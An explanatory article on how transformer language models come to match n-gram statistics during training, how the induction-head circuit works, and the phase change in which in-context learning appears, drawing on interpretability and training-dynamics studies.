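# The order in which transformers learn n-gram statistics, induction heads and in-context learning

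## N-gram predictors, attention heads and the induction circuit

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. A transformer language model learns to predict what comes next in a text by training on a very large collection of text, called the training corpus. Early in training, it gives a high probability to common words, and a little later also to words that often follow the current word. It then forms internal parts that detect patterns earlier in the text it is reading and continue them. The best known is the induction head, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic described in 2021. Its formation coincides with a large gain in in-context learning, the model's ability to predict better the more of a text it has read.

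The order in which transformers learn n-gram statistics, induction heads and in-context learning interests researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a network computes its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes studying how models change during training as one of the field's tools, alongside methods that analyze a trained model.

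### Next-token prediction and its loss

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000 entries. The cuts can depend on spacing. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name Ralph, which is one token after a space and two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one.

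At every position, the model outputs a number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentiated values. The cross-entropy loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0.69 nats if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and 10.8 nats if it spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens. Lowering the average loss by even 0.4 nats multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 1.5 on (geometric) average.

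Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, write the loss separately for each position $k$. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\ell_k(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\ln p_w\left(t^i_{k+1}\mid t^i_1,\dots,t^i_k\right)$$

Here $w$ denotes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), $n$ is the number of texts, and $t^i_k$ is the $k$-th token of text $i$. Training reduces the loss averaged over all positions. Comparing the losses at separate positions shows how much easier prediction gets as the text goes on, which cannot be seen from the average.

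In each training step, the model processes a batch of text and an optimisation algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss on that batch. To follow this process, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at chosen moments. A gradual change that happens between two neighbouring checkpoints looks instantaneous. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained their small models for 10,000 steps, about 10 billion tokens, and kept 200 checkpoints of each, one every 50 steps. For their larger models, up to 13 billion parameters, they had only 14 or 15, most of them at doubling intervals.

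### Counting in the corpus and counting in the text

An n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens. A corpus n-gram predictor takes the last $n-1$ tokens and predicts whatever tended to follow them in the training corpus. The unigram predictor ($n=1$) ignores the text altogether and goes by overall frequency, the bigram predictor ($n=2$) uses the current token, and the trigram predictor uses the current token and the one before. Take a corpus of sixteen tokens:

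> the cat sat . the cat ran . the dog sat . a cat sat .

Leaving out the full stops, its bigram counts are these:

| Current token | next: cat | next: dog | next: sat | next: ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After "cat", the corpus bigram predictor gives "sat" a probability of 2/3 and "ran" 1/3. The unigram predictor gives "sat" 3/16 regardless of what came before. The trigram predictor distinguishes "the cat" from "a cat". It gives "sat" and "ran" 1/2 each after "the cat", and gives "sat" a probability of 1 after "a cat". A trained transformer has no table of n-gram counts, so when its predictions match these probabilities, its weights must encode the statistics.

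Suppose the model reads a new text that runs "the cat ran . a cat". The corpus bigram and trigram predictors still prefer "sat". The in-context bigram predictor, which counts only within the new text, predicts "ran" because "ran" followed the one earlier "cat". It works equally well for two tokens that were never adjacent in the corpus, but it can't predict what follows a token the first time that token appears in the text. Papers often use "bigram" for both kinds of statistic, which makes them easy to confuse. The model stores corpus bigram statistics in its weights but has to compute in-context ones afresh for every text.

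Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, built artificial data that pull the two apart. Their sequences consist of single characters, 65 in all, and most characters follow one another with the bigram frequencies of a small Shakespeare corpus. A few "trigger" characters break the rule. For each new sequence the researchers draw a fresh output character for every trigger, in most of their experiments uniformly at random, and within that sequence the trigger always leads to it. If $q_1,\dots,q_K$ are the triggers and $o_1,\dots,o_K$ their outputs in sequence $n$, the probability that character $j$ follows character $i$ is

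$$p_n(j\mid i)=\begin{cases}\pi_b(j\mid i) & \text{if } i \text{ is not a trigger}\\ 1 \text{ if } j=o_k,\ \text{otherwise } 0 & \text{if } i=q_k\end{cases}$$

where $\pi_b$ is the fixed Shakespeare table. Corpus statistics are all a model needs for ordinary characters. With random outputs they are no help with what follows a trigger, and the model can only get that right by finding the trigger's earlier appearance in the same sequence.

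### Attention heads and the residual stream

Finding an earlier appearance means moving information from one position in the text to another, and in a transformer only the attention heads do that. The model keeps one long vector of numbers for each position. The vector starts out as the embedding of the token there, a learned list of numbers that stands for the token, and every layer then adds something to it. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, simplified a little, layer $\ell$ does the following:

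$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

The attention term is a sum over several heads that run in parallel. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that processes each position on its own. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into logits. Because each layer adds its output to the vector, a later layer can pick out what an earlier one added unless a layer in between has erased it. The vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a single head typically writes into 64 or 128 of them, which leaves room for several pieces of information side by side.

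A head has two parts, and Elhage and colleagues showed that one can study them separately. The query-key part, or QK circuit, settles where the head looks. The head multiplies the vector $x_i$ at the current position by one matrix to get a query, $q_i=W_Qx_i$, and multiplies the vector at each position $j$ up to and including the current one by another to get a key, $k_j=W_Kx_j$. The better a key matches the query, the larger the attention weight $a_{i,j}$:

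$$a_{i,j}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the head. The weights from one position add up to one. The output-value part, or OV circuit, settles what the head copies once it is looking somewhere. It adds $W_O\sum_j a_{i,j}W_Vx_j$ to the residual stream at position $i$. A head can thus attend to a token because of one property and copy something quite different about it, and the induction circuit depends on exactly this freedom.

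When a model has two or more attention layers, a later head can use an earlier head's output. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and distinguish three types. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output feeds into the later head's queries, and in K-composition it feeds into the keys. Both change which positions the later head attends to. In V-composition, the output feeds into the values, which changes what the later head copies.

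### What models of different depth can compute

Elhage and colleagues trained very small transformers without MLP layers and used the weights to work out what a model of each depth computes. A model with no attention layers embeds the current token and then unembeds it. It can't move information between positions, so the best it can do is reproduce the bigram statistics of the corpus. Every deeper transformer also has this direct path from embedding to unembedding, which tends to supply the bigrams that no broader rule covers, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

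One attention layer adds skip-trigrams. These are patterns of the form "A … B C", in which an earlier token A and the current token B together raise the probability of C. For example, if "Israel" occurs earlier and the current token is "K", a head may raise the probability of "nes", which continues the word "Knesset". A few heads attend mainly by position, to the current token or the one just before it, which lets the model represent ordinary trigrams. Most heads copy, meaning that they attend to an earlier token that could plausibly come next and raise its probability. In one such model, a test on the weights showed that 10 of the 12 heads copied to a significant degree. Copying is already a primitive form of in-context learning, but it relies on corpus statistics to determine where a copied token would be plausible.

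Skip-trigrams also have a built-in fault. The head's attention depends on both A and B, but the tokens it promotes depend only on A. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the source token "keep" promotes both "mind" and "bay" whichever word is current. Elhage and colleagues found many cases of this.

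Two layers make composition possible, and in the two-layer model that they took apart its main use was to build induction heads.

### The induction circuit, step by step

Given the sequence A B C D A, where the letters stand for arbitrary tokens, the standard induction circuit uses two attention heads to predict that the next token is B.

The previous-token head sits in the first layer. At each position it attends to the previous position, which it can do from positional information alone, and copies that token's identity into the current position's residual stream. Bietti and colleagues describe the copy as a remapping, in which the head writes the token in a different code from the one the model uses for a position's own token, so the two do not interfere. After the first layer, the residual stream at position 2 encodes both its own token, B, and the token before it, A.

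The induction head is in a later layer. At position 5, it forms its query from the current token, A. Its keys come from the previous-token head's output, so each position's key encodes the token before it.

| Position | Own token | What the previous-token head added | Match with the query "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing came before | no |
| 2 | B | A came before | yes |
| 3 | C | B came before | no |
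| 4 | D | C came before | no |
| 5 | A | D came before | no |

The induction head therefore attends to position 2. Position 1, which contains an A, gets little attention because the head's keys don't depend on a position's own token. The OV part of the head then reads the token at position 2, B, and adds to position 5 a vector that raises the logit of B. If the current token has not occurred before, the head in the models of Elhage and colleagues attends to a special start token instead and adds almost nothing.

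The joint between the two heads is K-composition. Ignoring the scaling factor, the part of the attention score that does the work is

$$x_i^\top\, W_Q^{\top}W_K\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\; x_{j-1}$$

with $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ for the copying matrix of the previous-token head. The expression compares the token at the current position $i$ with the token at $j-1$, one place before the position $j$ that receives the attention. When the matrices in the middle reward sameness, the head lands one step after each earlier copy of the current token. Nothing here depends on which token A is or which token B is. That is why the circuit also works on sequences of random tokens, where a table of corpus statistics would be useless.

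A single standard layer cannot do this. In the first layer, the key at position 2 is computed only from the token B and its position, so no choice of weights can make the score high only when A came before. The score would have to depend on three tokens, but a single head's score depends on only two. Bietti and colleagues measured the gap. After a trigger had first appeared in a sequence, a two-layer transformer predicted its output correctly more than 99% of the time when the triggers were the same in all sequences, and 95% of the time when they varied. A one-layer transformer was correct around 55% of the time. That is far better than guessing among 65 characters, so one layer does use some information from the context, probably through cruder copying of the kind that Elhage and colleagues saw.

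The word "standard" matters, because the obstacle lies in the keys and a small change to the architecture removes it. Olsson and colleagues let each head blend the key at a position with the key one place earlier:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number the model learns for each head, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. With these "smeared" keys, position 2 contains information about A from the start, and one-layer models develop in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack.

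Real heads are somewhat more complicated than the diagram. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the account in two-layer models in a comment published with the paper of Olsson and colleagues. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with perfect attention to the previous token preserved 99% of what the head contributed to the loss. Replacing the induction head's attention with a rule that attended only to exact matches and the first token preserved about 65%, so the rule leaves out a fair amount of what the head does. Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the code behind their diagram of which heads feed into which. The corrected diagram still showed the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads turned out also to rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

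The sequence of depths (bigrams with no attention layer, skip-trigrams with one, induction with two) comes from comparing finished models of different sizes. It shows what each depth can express, not the order in which a model learns during training. A two-layer model could in principle build its induction circuit before it had a decent bigram table, or build both together. Determining the order requires checkpoints of a single model as it trains.

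### Three scores for following the change

To compare checkpoints, researchers need metrics they can compute for any model without analyzing its weights. Later papers repeatedly use three metrics from Olsson and colleagues, sometimes with small variations.

The previous-token score is a head's average attention to the position just before, measured on ordinary text of length $T$:

$$\text{previous-token score}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}a_{i,i-1}$$

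The score ranges from 0 to 1. It does not measure anything about the OV side, so a head can score close to 1 even if no later head uses its output.

For the prefix-matching score, the researchers feed the model a random sequence of $L$ tokens and then the same sequence again. At position $i$ in the second copy, the current token's earlier occurrence is at $i-L$ and the token that followed it is at $i-L+1$. The score is the average attention to that place:

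$$\text{prefix-matching score}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L}a_{i,\,i-L+1}$$

Olsson and colleagues used four copies of a sequence of 25 random tokens, extending the same average to the later copies. Random tokens keep a head from raising its score merely by attending to plausible continuations. Like the previous-token score, this one measures only where a head attends. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that match prefixes well but lower the probability of the token they attend to. Their definition of an induction head therefore also requires copying, which they score separately from −1 to 1. The definition has no sharp cutoff, since one head that they present as an induction head, and that helps with translation, scores 0.85 on prefix matching and only 0.20 on copying. A high prefix-matching score also doesn't show which mechanism a head uses.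 In small attention-only models the score agrees well with a measure of K-composition taken from the weights, but a head that finds its target by a second, position-based method would score just as well.

The in-context learning score belongs to the model as a whole:

$$\text{in-context learning score}=\ell_{500}-\ell_{50}$$

The in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. Olsson and colleagues chose these positions more or less arbitrarily, but other choices gave similar results. A model that gains from context has a negative score, and a lower score means a larger gain. (The researchers sometimes reverse the sign and report 0.4 nats of in-context learning.) The score does not directly test the narrower sense of "in-context learning" used elsewhere, which is the ability to pick up a task such as translation from a few examples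 in the prompt.

The score is also a difference between two losses, so it doesn't show how large either one is. After the phase change in which induction heads form, the score is near −0.4 for both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter one. The large model predicts much better at both positions, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measurement begins. The score can even improve when a model gets worse. Olsson and colleagues ablated (removed) heads one at a time from their small attention-only models, and for most heads other than induction heads, the removal increased measured in-context learning. Their explanation is that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or the context, so damage to the model's general knowledge leaves more for the context to contribute.

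## Language models match longer and longer n-grams as they train

Researchers can study the order of learning without looking inside the network. They give every checkpoint the same text and compare its probabilities with those of unigram, bigram and longer n-gram predictors built from the corpus. This works for any language model, including those without attention heads.

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen compared models' predictions during training with unigram and bigram distributions. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The predictions first approached the unigram distribution, then the bigram distribution, and later moved away from both. The models included LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time.

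Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, extended the comparison to 5-grams. They trained a GPT-2 transformer with 124 million parameters five times, with a new random seed and data order each time, and kept 222 checkpoints per run. Text sampled from these checkpoints makes the early stages easy to see. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, a model could continue "This is" with "a great way to make a difference in your life". (The researchers sampled at a low temperature, which favours the likeliest tokens and so exaggerates the repetition.)

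They also recorded the models' surprisal (the loss on a single token) for each of a million tokens. Its correlation with unigram surprisal peaked near step 1,000 of a million training steps. The correlations with 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram surprisal then peaked in that order.

Models get worse at predicting some tokens as they move past a stage. Chang and colleagues identified 122 tokens that were very improbable given the four tokens before them, but that the models seemed to have learned very early. For 89% of these, surprisal reached its lowest point in the first 1,000 steps and then rose substantially. A unigram predictor assigns such a token a probability equal to its overall frequency, which is higher than the probability it gets from a predictor that uses the context.

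### The same order in 1,418 checkpoints

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested whether the order holds beyond small transformers. They analyzed 1,418 checkpoints from three groups of models:

| Group | Architecture and parameters | Runs | Training corpus | Training steps | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
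| Pythia | transformers, 14 million to 12 billion | 10 per size up to 410 million, 1 per larger size | The Pile | 143,000 | 2 million |
| Open-GPT2 | transformers, 117 and 345 million | 4 per size | OpenWebText | 400,000 | 0.5 million |
| Parc | transformer (160 million), Mamba (130 million), RWKV (169 million) | 6 per architecture | OpenWebText | 4,000 | 0.5 million |

Much of the work on learning order uses Pythia, a suite of models that the research group EleutherAI released with their training checkpoints. Michaelov and colleagues trained the Parc models themselves, using the transformer, Mamba and RWKV architectures. Mamba and RWKV carry forward a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, whereas a transformer can access individual earlier tokens directly. For each seed, all three architectures received the same sequences at the same steps and used the same tokenizer, so differences between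 them can't come from the data.

The test items were single words in sentences from FineWeb, a large web corpus. The main analysis used 77,999 words. The researchers discarded any sentence that appeared in either training corpus, whether in full or cut off after the test word, so a model could not have memorised the sentences whole, though it had seen many of the short word sequences in them.

For each word, the researchers computed n-gram probabilities for $n$ from 1 to 5, using the corpus on which the model had trained. Long n-grams often have a count of zero, so they used a rule called Stupid Backoff:

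$$\hat p_n(w\mid \text{last } n-1 \text{ words})=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\text{count of the whole } n\text{-gram}}{\text{count of its first } n-1 \text{ words}} & \text{if the } n\text{-gram occurs}\\[2ex] 0.4\;\hat p_{n-1}(w\mid \text{last } n-2 \text{ words}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the sixteen-token corpus about cats and dogs above, "a cat ran" never occurs, so the rule multiplies the bigram probability of "ran" after "cat", 1/3, by 0.4 to get about 0.13. The results don't sum to one over the vocabulary, but they work about as well as normalised estimates on corpora of this size.

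At every checkpoint, Michaelov and colleagues correlated the model's log-probabilities with those of each n-gram predictor. In all the models, the correlations with shorter n-grams peaked before those with longer ones. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models. The smaller models ended up matching 5-grams about as well as the larger ones did, but stayed more correlated with unigrams and bigrams.

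The three Parc architectures made similar predictions. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of any two Parc models at the same step correlated at 0.93 or higher, even if one was a transformer and the other was not. However, the Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained on only about 2 billion tokens, so the comparison covers early training and provides little evidence about later differences.

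### What the 98% figure means

The n-gram predictors also correlate with one another, since a word that is common overall tends to be common after many four-word sequences. A model could therefore seem to match 5-grams merely because it matches word frequency. To separate the two, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a linear regression at each checkpoint:

$$\log p_{\text{model}}(w)=\beta_0+\beta_1\log \hat p_1(w)+\beta_5\log \hat p_5(w)+\beta_s\,\mathrm{sim}(w)+\text{error}$$

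The last predictor, $\mathrm{sim}(w)$, measures how close the word is in meaning to the words before it. It is the cosine similarity between the word's embedding and the average embedding of its context, using embeddings from a separate program called fastText. The researchers rescaled all variables to the same spread, so the coefficients are comparable.

The coefficients went through three phases in every model. In phase 1, the unigram coefficient rose steeply from about zero, while the 5-gram coefficient dipped slightly below zero. In phase 2, the unigram coefficient fell and the 5-gram coefficient rose. Both levelled off in phase 3. Semantic similarity began to contribute during phase 1 and continued to do so for the rest of training, even with both n-gram predictors in the regression.

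The regression fit best when the unigram coefficient peaked, explaining between 86% and 98% of the variance in log-probabilities, depending on the model. At that point the models were still very poor and did little more than reproduce word frequencies, which are one of the predictors. The fit then dropped sharply, although after the first steps of training it never fell below 50% again. It dropped most in the largest models, which were by then already ahead on standard benchmarks, so they must have been using information that the three predictors lack.

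The unigram coefficient also stayed above zero. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that even late in training, the models give common words more probability than 5-gram counts warrant. This may be partly sensible, because most 5-grams are rare, which makes their counts noisy. People who build n-gram models routinely blend in shorter n-grams for that reason.

The order was much more stable than the timing. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but among the Open-GPT2 models, the larger ones generally went through them later. The models trained on OpenWebText generally needed fewer steps than the Pythia models, even though each step contained only a quarter as many tokens.

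### Scoring models on text made from n-grams

Any decent language model will agree with n-gram predictors to some extent on ordinary text. To avoid this problem, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, used synthetic text. They counted the unigrams and bigrams in the Pile and used the counts to generate sequences of 2,049 tokens. For the unigram text, they drew each token independently according to its overall frequency. For the bigram text, they drew each token according to how often it follows the previous one in the Pile. Apart from these statistics, the text is as random as possible.

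The best predictor of bigram text is the corpus bigram predictor. Its average loss equals the entropy of the text, which is 2.04 bits per byte (2.89 for unigram text). Anything a model has learned about English beyond bigram statistics does not help it predict bigram text, and can make its predictions worse.

Belrose and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia checkpoints on unigram and bigram text. The loss fell steeply to a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier on unigram text than on bigram text. It then rose until about step 1,000 and afterwards fell again. The curves varied very little across random seeds.

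The loss on bigram text rises because the models learn to use more context, which improves their predictions on real English but makes them worse on bigram text. After "on the other", for example, a model that has learned longer patterns gives most of its probability to "hand". In bigram text, however, the next token depends only on "other", so it could be any of the many words that follow "other" in the corpus, and the model has a high loss whenever it isn't "hand".

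Belrose and colleagues suggest that in-context learning causes the later fall. Several hundred tokens of bigram text give a model plenty of evidence that the text is not normal English. To check this explanation, they plotted the loss of Pythia-12B against position in the sequence at six training steps. Early in training, the loss was about the same at all positions, so more context did not help. By step 1,000, the model predicted unigram text better towards the end of the sequence, and this improvement grew after step 8,000. On bigram text, a similar improvement appeared only after step 8,000.

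These dates only partly fit the explanation. The loss on bigram text begins to fall after about step 1,000, well before the in-context gain appears in Pythia-12B, so something else may have started the fall. Six checkpoints are also too few to date the gain closely. The test also doesn't show how the model uses the context. The model could be counting bigrams within the sequence, as an induction head does, or detecting that the text has no structure beyond bigrams and using the bigram statistics in its weights. Both would lower the loss at later positions.

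The smallest models' loss on this text rose again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that more sophisticated features displace n-gram features in small networks, while larger networks have room for both.

### N-gram statistics in the weights

The unigram distribution has the simplest known location. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked for a single vector $d$ in the model's final vector space that the unembedding matrix $W$ turns into word frequencies:

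$$\mathrm{softmax}(W d)\approx p_{\text{unigram}}$$

They found such a direction in every model family they examined, including fully trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Untrained models don't have one. In Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, it formed within a few hundred training steps, on almost the same schedule at every size.

Finished models still use it. At each position, Liu and colleagues split the final vector into a multiple $\lambda$ of $d$ and a remainder that is perpendicular to $d$. The model's prediction then takes the form

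$$p(w\mid \text{context})\;\propto\; p_{\text{unigram}}(w)^{\lambda}\,L_{\text{context}}(w)$$

where $L_{\text{context}}$ comes from the remainder. In Llama models, $\lambda$ was high at the start of a passage and fell as the model read on. If the researchers shuffled the tokens of the passage, so that there was little to learn from the context, it stayed high. The unigram predictor therefore survives as a fallback for uninformative text. (In Llama-3.1-70B, $\lambda$ even became negative on long coherent passages, which means that this component pushed common words down.)

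Predicting bigrams takes a more complex mechanism. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched Pythia and GPT-2 models for a small set of weights that makes bigram predictions by itself. They froze each model and trained a mask that kept some weights and set the rest to zero. The training objective pushed the masked model's output toward the corpus bigram distribution and added a penalty for each weight kept. They always kept the embeddings and unembeddings.

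In every model, the search found a subnetwork whose surprisal had a correlation above 0.95 with bigram surprisal. About 10 million weights were enough to come close to the best possible match, whatever the model's size. In Pythia-1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the non-embedding weights had a correlation of 0.959, compared with 0.632 for the full model. The largest share of the subnetwork's weights was in the first MLP layer. The embedding and unembedding matrices alone reached 0.628, so the direct path that supplies bigram statistics in the attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues isn't sufficient here.

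Chang and Bergen repeated the search at 16 checkpoints of Pythia-1B. The subnetwork matched bigrams best at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model had come closest to them, so the model was still improving its bigram statistics while its overall predictions were moving away from them. The subnetwork lasted until the end of training, at step 143,000, but became less compact. Half a million weights reached a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 and 0.919 at the end. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model partly reuses these weights for more nuanced predictions.

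Searches of this kind tend to find a matching subnetwork even when the model hasn't been trained. In an untrained Pythia-1B, the same method (with no penalty on size) found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.896. When Chang and Bergen gave the untrained model the trained model's embeddings and unembeddings, the correlation rose to 0.986, about the same as in the trained model. Much of the bigram information must therefore be in the embeddings, and random layers contain enough variety for a mask to extract it.

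Ablation provides the better evidence that the trained model relies on these particular weights. Removing the bigram subnetwork from a finished model made it repeat a single frequent token, while removing the same number of random weights from the same layers had almost no effect. Even so, Chang and Bergen do not claim that the full model first makes a bigram prediction and then refines it.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found individual neurons that detect n-grams in the MLP layers of Meta's OPT models, which have between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. Each of these layers' neurons outputs zero unless it is active. They counted a neuron as a token detector if it responded to at most five tokens, was active at least 95% of the time when one of them appeared, and was almost never active otherwise. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351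 token detectors, all in the first half of its layers. One, which was active for "weather" in its various spellings, raised the probability of "patterns" and "conditions", much as a row of a bigram table would, and lowered that of "weather" itself. Other neurons detected particular bigrams and trigrams.

Larger OPT models had more of these detectors, except for the 350-million-parameter model, which is also the only one that applies normalisation after each attention and MLP block instead of before. Voita and colleagues looked for n-gram detectors only in fully trained models, so their work shows that these neurons exist at the end of training, but not when they form.

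*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) fills a little of this gap for Pythia. It compares checkpoints by fitting one shared set of features to several at once. Some features that respond to a single word piece, such as "-ans" in "vans", appear within the first billion tokens of training. Later, features tend to respond to whole groups of words, such as nouns formed from verbs. This is a trend across the set of features, so many individual detectors could still survive, as the OPT results suggest.

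### What a match with n-grams implies

A model can match bigram probabilities without storing a bigram table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a full table would have 2.5 billion entries. The smallest Pythia model has only 14 million parameters but goes through the same stages as the others, so it must use some compressed approximation. When Michaelov and colleagues predicted the Pythia models' output from n-grams in OpenWebText, and the other models' output from n-grams in the Pile, the regressions hardly changed from those using the original corpora. Much of what they measure is therefore common to English web text in general.

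For longer n-grams, a model's behaviour is even weaker evidence of its mechanism. Words that often follow the last four words are more likely to come next, so a model that predicted them from grammar and meaning would agree with 5-gram counts without having stored any 5-grams. Chang and colleagues similarly note that surprisal can be the same at two points in training even if the model computes it differently.

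The timing of the stages also depends on how one measures them. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to read unigram and bigram log-probabilities from the internal vectors of Pythia models. They then measured how strongly the loss depends on the directions the probes found. In Pythia-1B, this dependence began to rise at step 16, before the model's predictions visibly matched the unigram and bigram statistics.

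The unembedding matrix can add a further delay, because every prediction passes through it and it is still changing rapidly at this stage. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found that in Pythia models it reorganises most between about steps 500 and 1,600. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B preferred "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", but applying the unembedding matrix from the end of training to the same step-1,000 vector produced a preference for "are". The vector already contained the information that the subject was plural, but the model could not yet use it to predict the right verb. The paper did not test n-grams, but the same delay could make an n-gram stage appear in the model's predictions later than the model learned the statistics behind it.

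The order appears in both correlations and artificial text, so none of this undermines it. LSTMs, Mamba and RWKV also match unigrams before bigrams, so attention heads can't be the general cause of the order.

A more general candidate is the distributional simplicity bias, the idea that neural networks learn simple statistics of their data before more complex ones. Belrose and colleagues took the idea from earlier work and extended it to text. Write a text as a long list $x$ of zeros and ones, with one entry for each combination of position and token. The average of an entry is the frequency of that token at that position. The average product of two neighbouring entries is the frequency of a bigram, and so on for longer n-grams. The average loss can then be expanded around the mean input $\mu$:

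$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal L(x)]=\sum_{\alpha}\frac{(\partial^{\alpha}\mathcal L)(\mu)}{\alpha!}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)^{\alpha}\big]$$

Each term pairs a statistic of the data with the network's sensitivity to it, and higher-order terms correspond to longer n-grams. The factorial in the denominator makes high-order terms small at the start of training. Belrose and colleagues argue that gradient descent therefore tends to learn low-order statistics first.

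This argument gives a reason to expect the order but doesn't prove it, since the sensitivities change during training. It also predicts the same behaviour in networks that don't process language, and Belrose and colleagues found it in image classifiers. They edited pictures so that the averages and pairwise correlations of the pixels matched those of another class. Early in training, the classifiers often assigned the edited pictures to that class, but later they did so much less.

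Michaelov and colleagues think the decisive factor may be the task of predicting the next word. Their experiments cannot separate the effect of the task from the effects of other things the models share, such as English text and training by gradient descent. Researchers can look more closely by training small transformers on artificial Markov chains, whose statistics they control exactly.

Attention heads still matter for how a transformer carries out the later stages, since without them it cannot get beyond bigrams.

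## The phase change in which induction heads form

Transformers, unlike 5-gram predictors, make better predictions by using text more than four words back, and most of this improvement appears in one short stretch of training. Olsson and colleagues found this phase change by following 34 transformers through training. Twelve were small models with one to six layers, half of them without MLP layers, and another twelve had the same designs but were trained on a corpus of internet books. Six "full-scale" models had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters, and the rest were used in an experiment with smeared keys. Each model was trained once.

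### What changes in the window

Before the phase change, the loss largely stops improving around the 50th token of a text, and afterwards it keeps falling as the text goes on. Early in training, the loss at the 500th token is less than 0.15 nats below the loss at the 50th. The difference grows to about 0.4 nats during the phase change and stays there for the rest of training. The paper's main text places the change at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 1–2% of the way through training for a large model. The technical details give about 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models.

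In the same window, some heads' prefix-matching scores rose abruptly in every model with more than one layer. One-layer models formed no induction heads and developed little in-context learning.

The change is big enough to see in the training loss, which falls more steeply for a while and leaves a bump in the curve. A skill such as arithmetic affects so few tokens that learning it would not visibly change the curve. Among the small models, the loss of the deeper ones also first separates from that of the one-layer model at this point.

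The average loss doesn't show which predictions are changing. To find out, Olsson and colleagues picked 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and recorded every checkpoint's loss on each one. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these lists of losses vary most, and plotted the checkpoints along the first two. The path each deeper model follows during training turns sharply in the window, unlike the one-layer model's, which means that the deeper models have begun to improve on different tokens from before.

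In the opening of *Harry Potter*, for example, a model after the phase change is much better at predicting the last piece of "Dursleys", a name that has already appeared several times. It is worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before. An in-context bigram predictor would make the same mistake.

The training schedule alone does not explain these simultaneous changes, because the one-layer models had the same schedule and went through no phase change. Olsson and colleagues reduced the weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero) in the small models only at about 5 billion tokens, after the window. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, rose until 1.5 billion tokens, overlapping with the start of the small models' window.

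### Making induction heads easier to form

If induction heads cause the gain, then an architecture that lets them form more easily should shift the gain as well. This was the purpose of the smeared keys, with which a position keeps a share $\sigma(\alpha)$ of its own key and takes the rest from the position before. Before scaling, the attention score becomes

$$q_i\cdot k_j^{\text{smeared}}=\sigma(\alpha)\;q_i\cdot k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\;q_i\cdot k_{j-1}$$

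The second term makes a comparison that requires a previous-token head in the standard induction circuit, so a head that learns a low $\sigma(\alpha)$ can find its target without relying on another layer.

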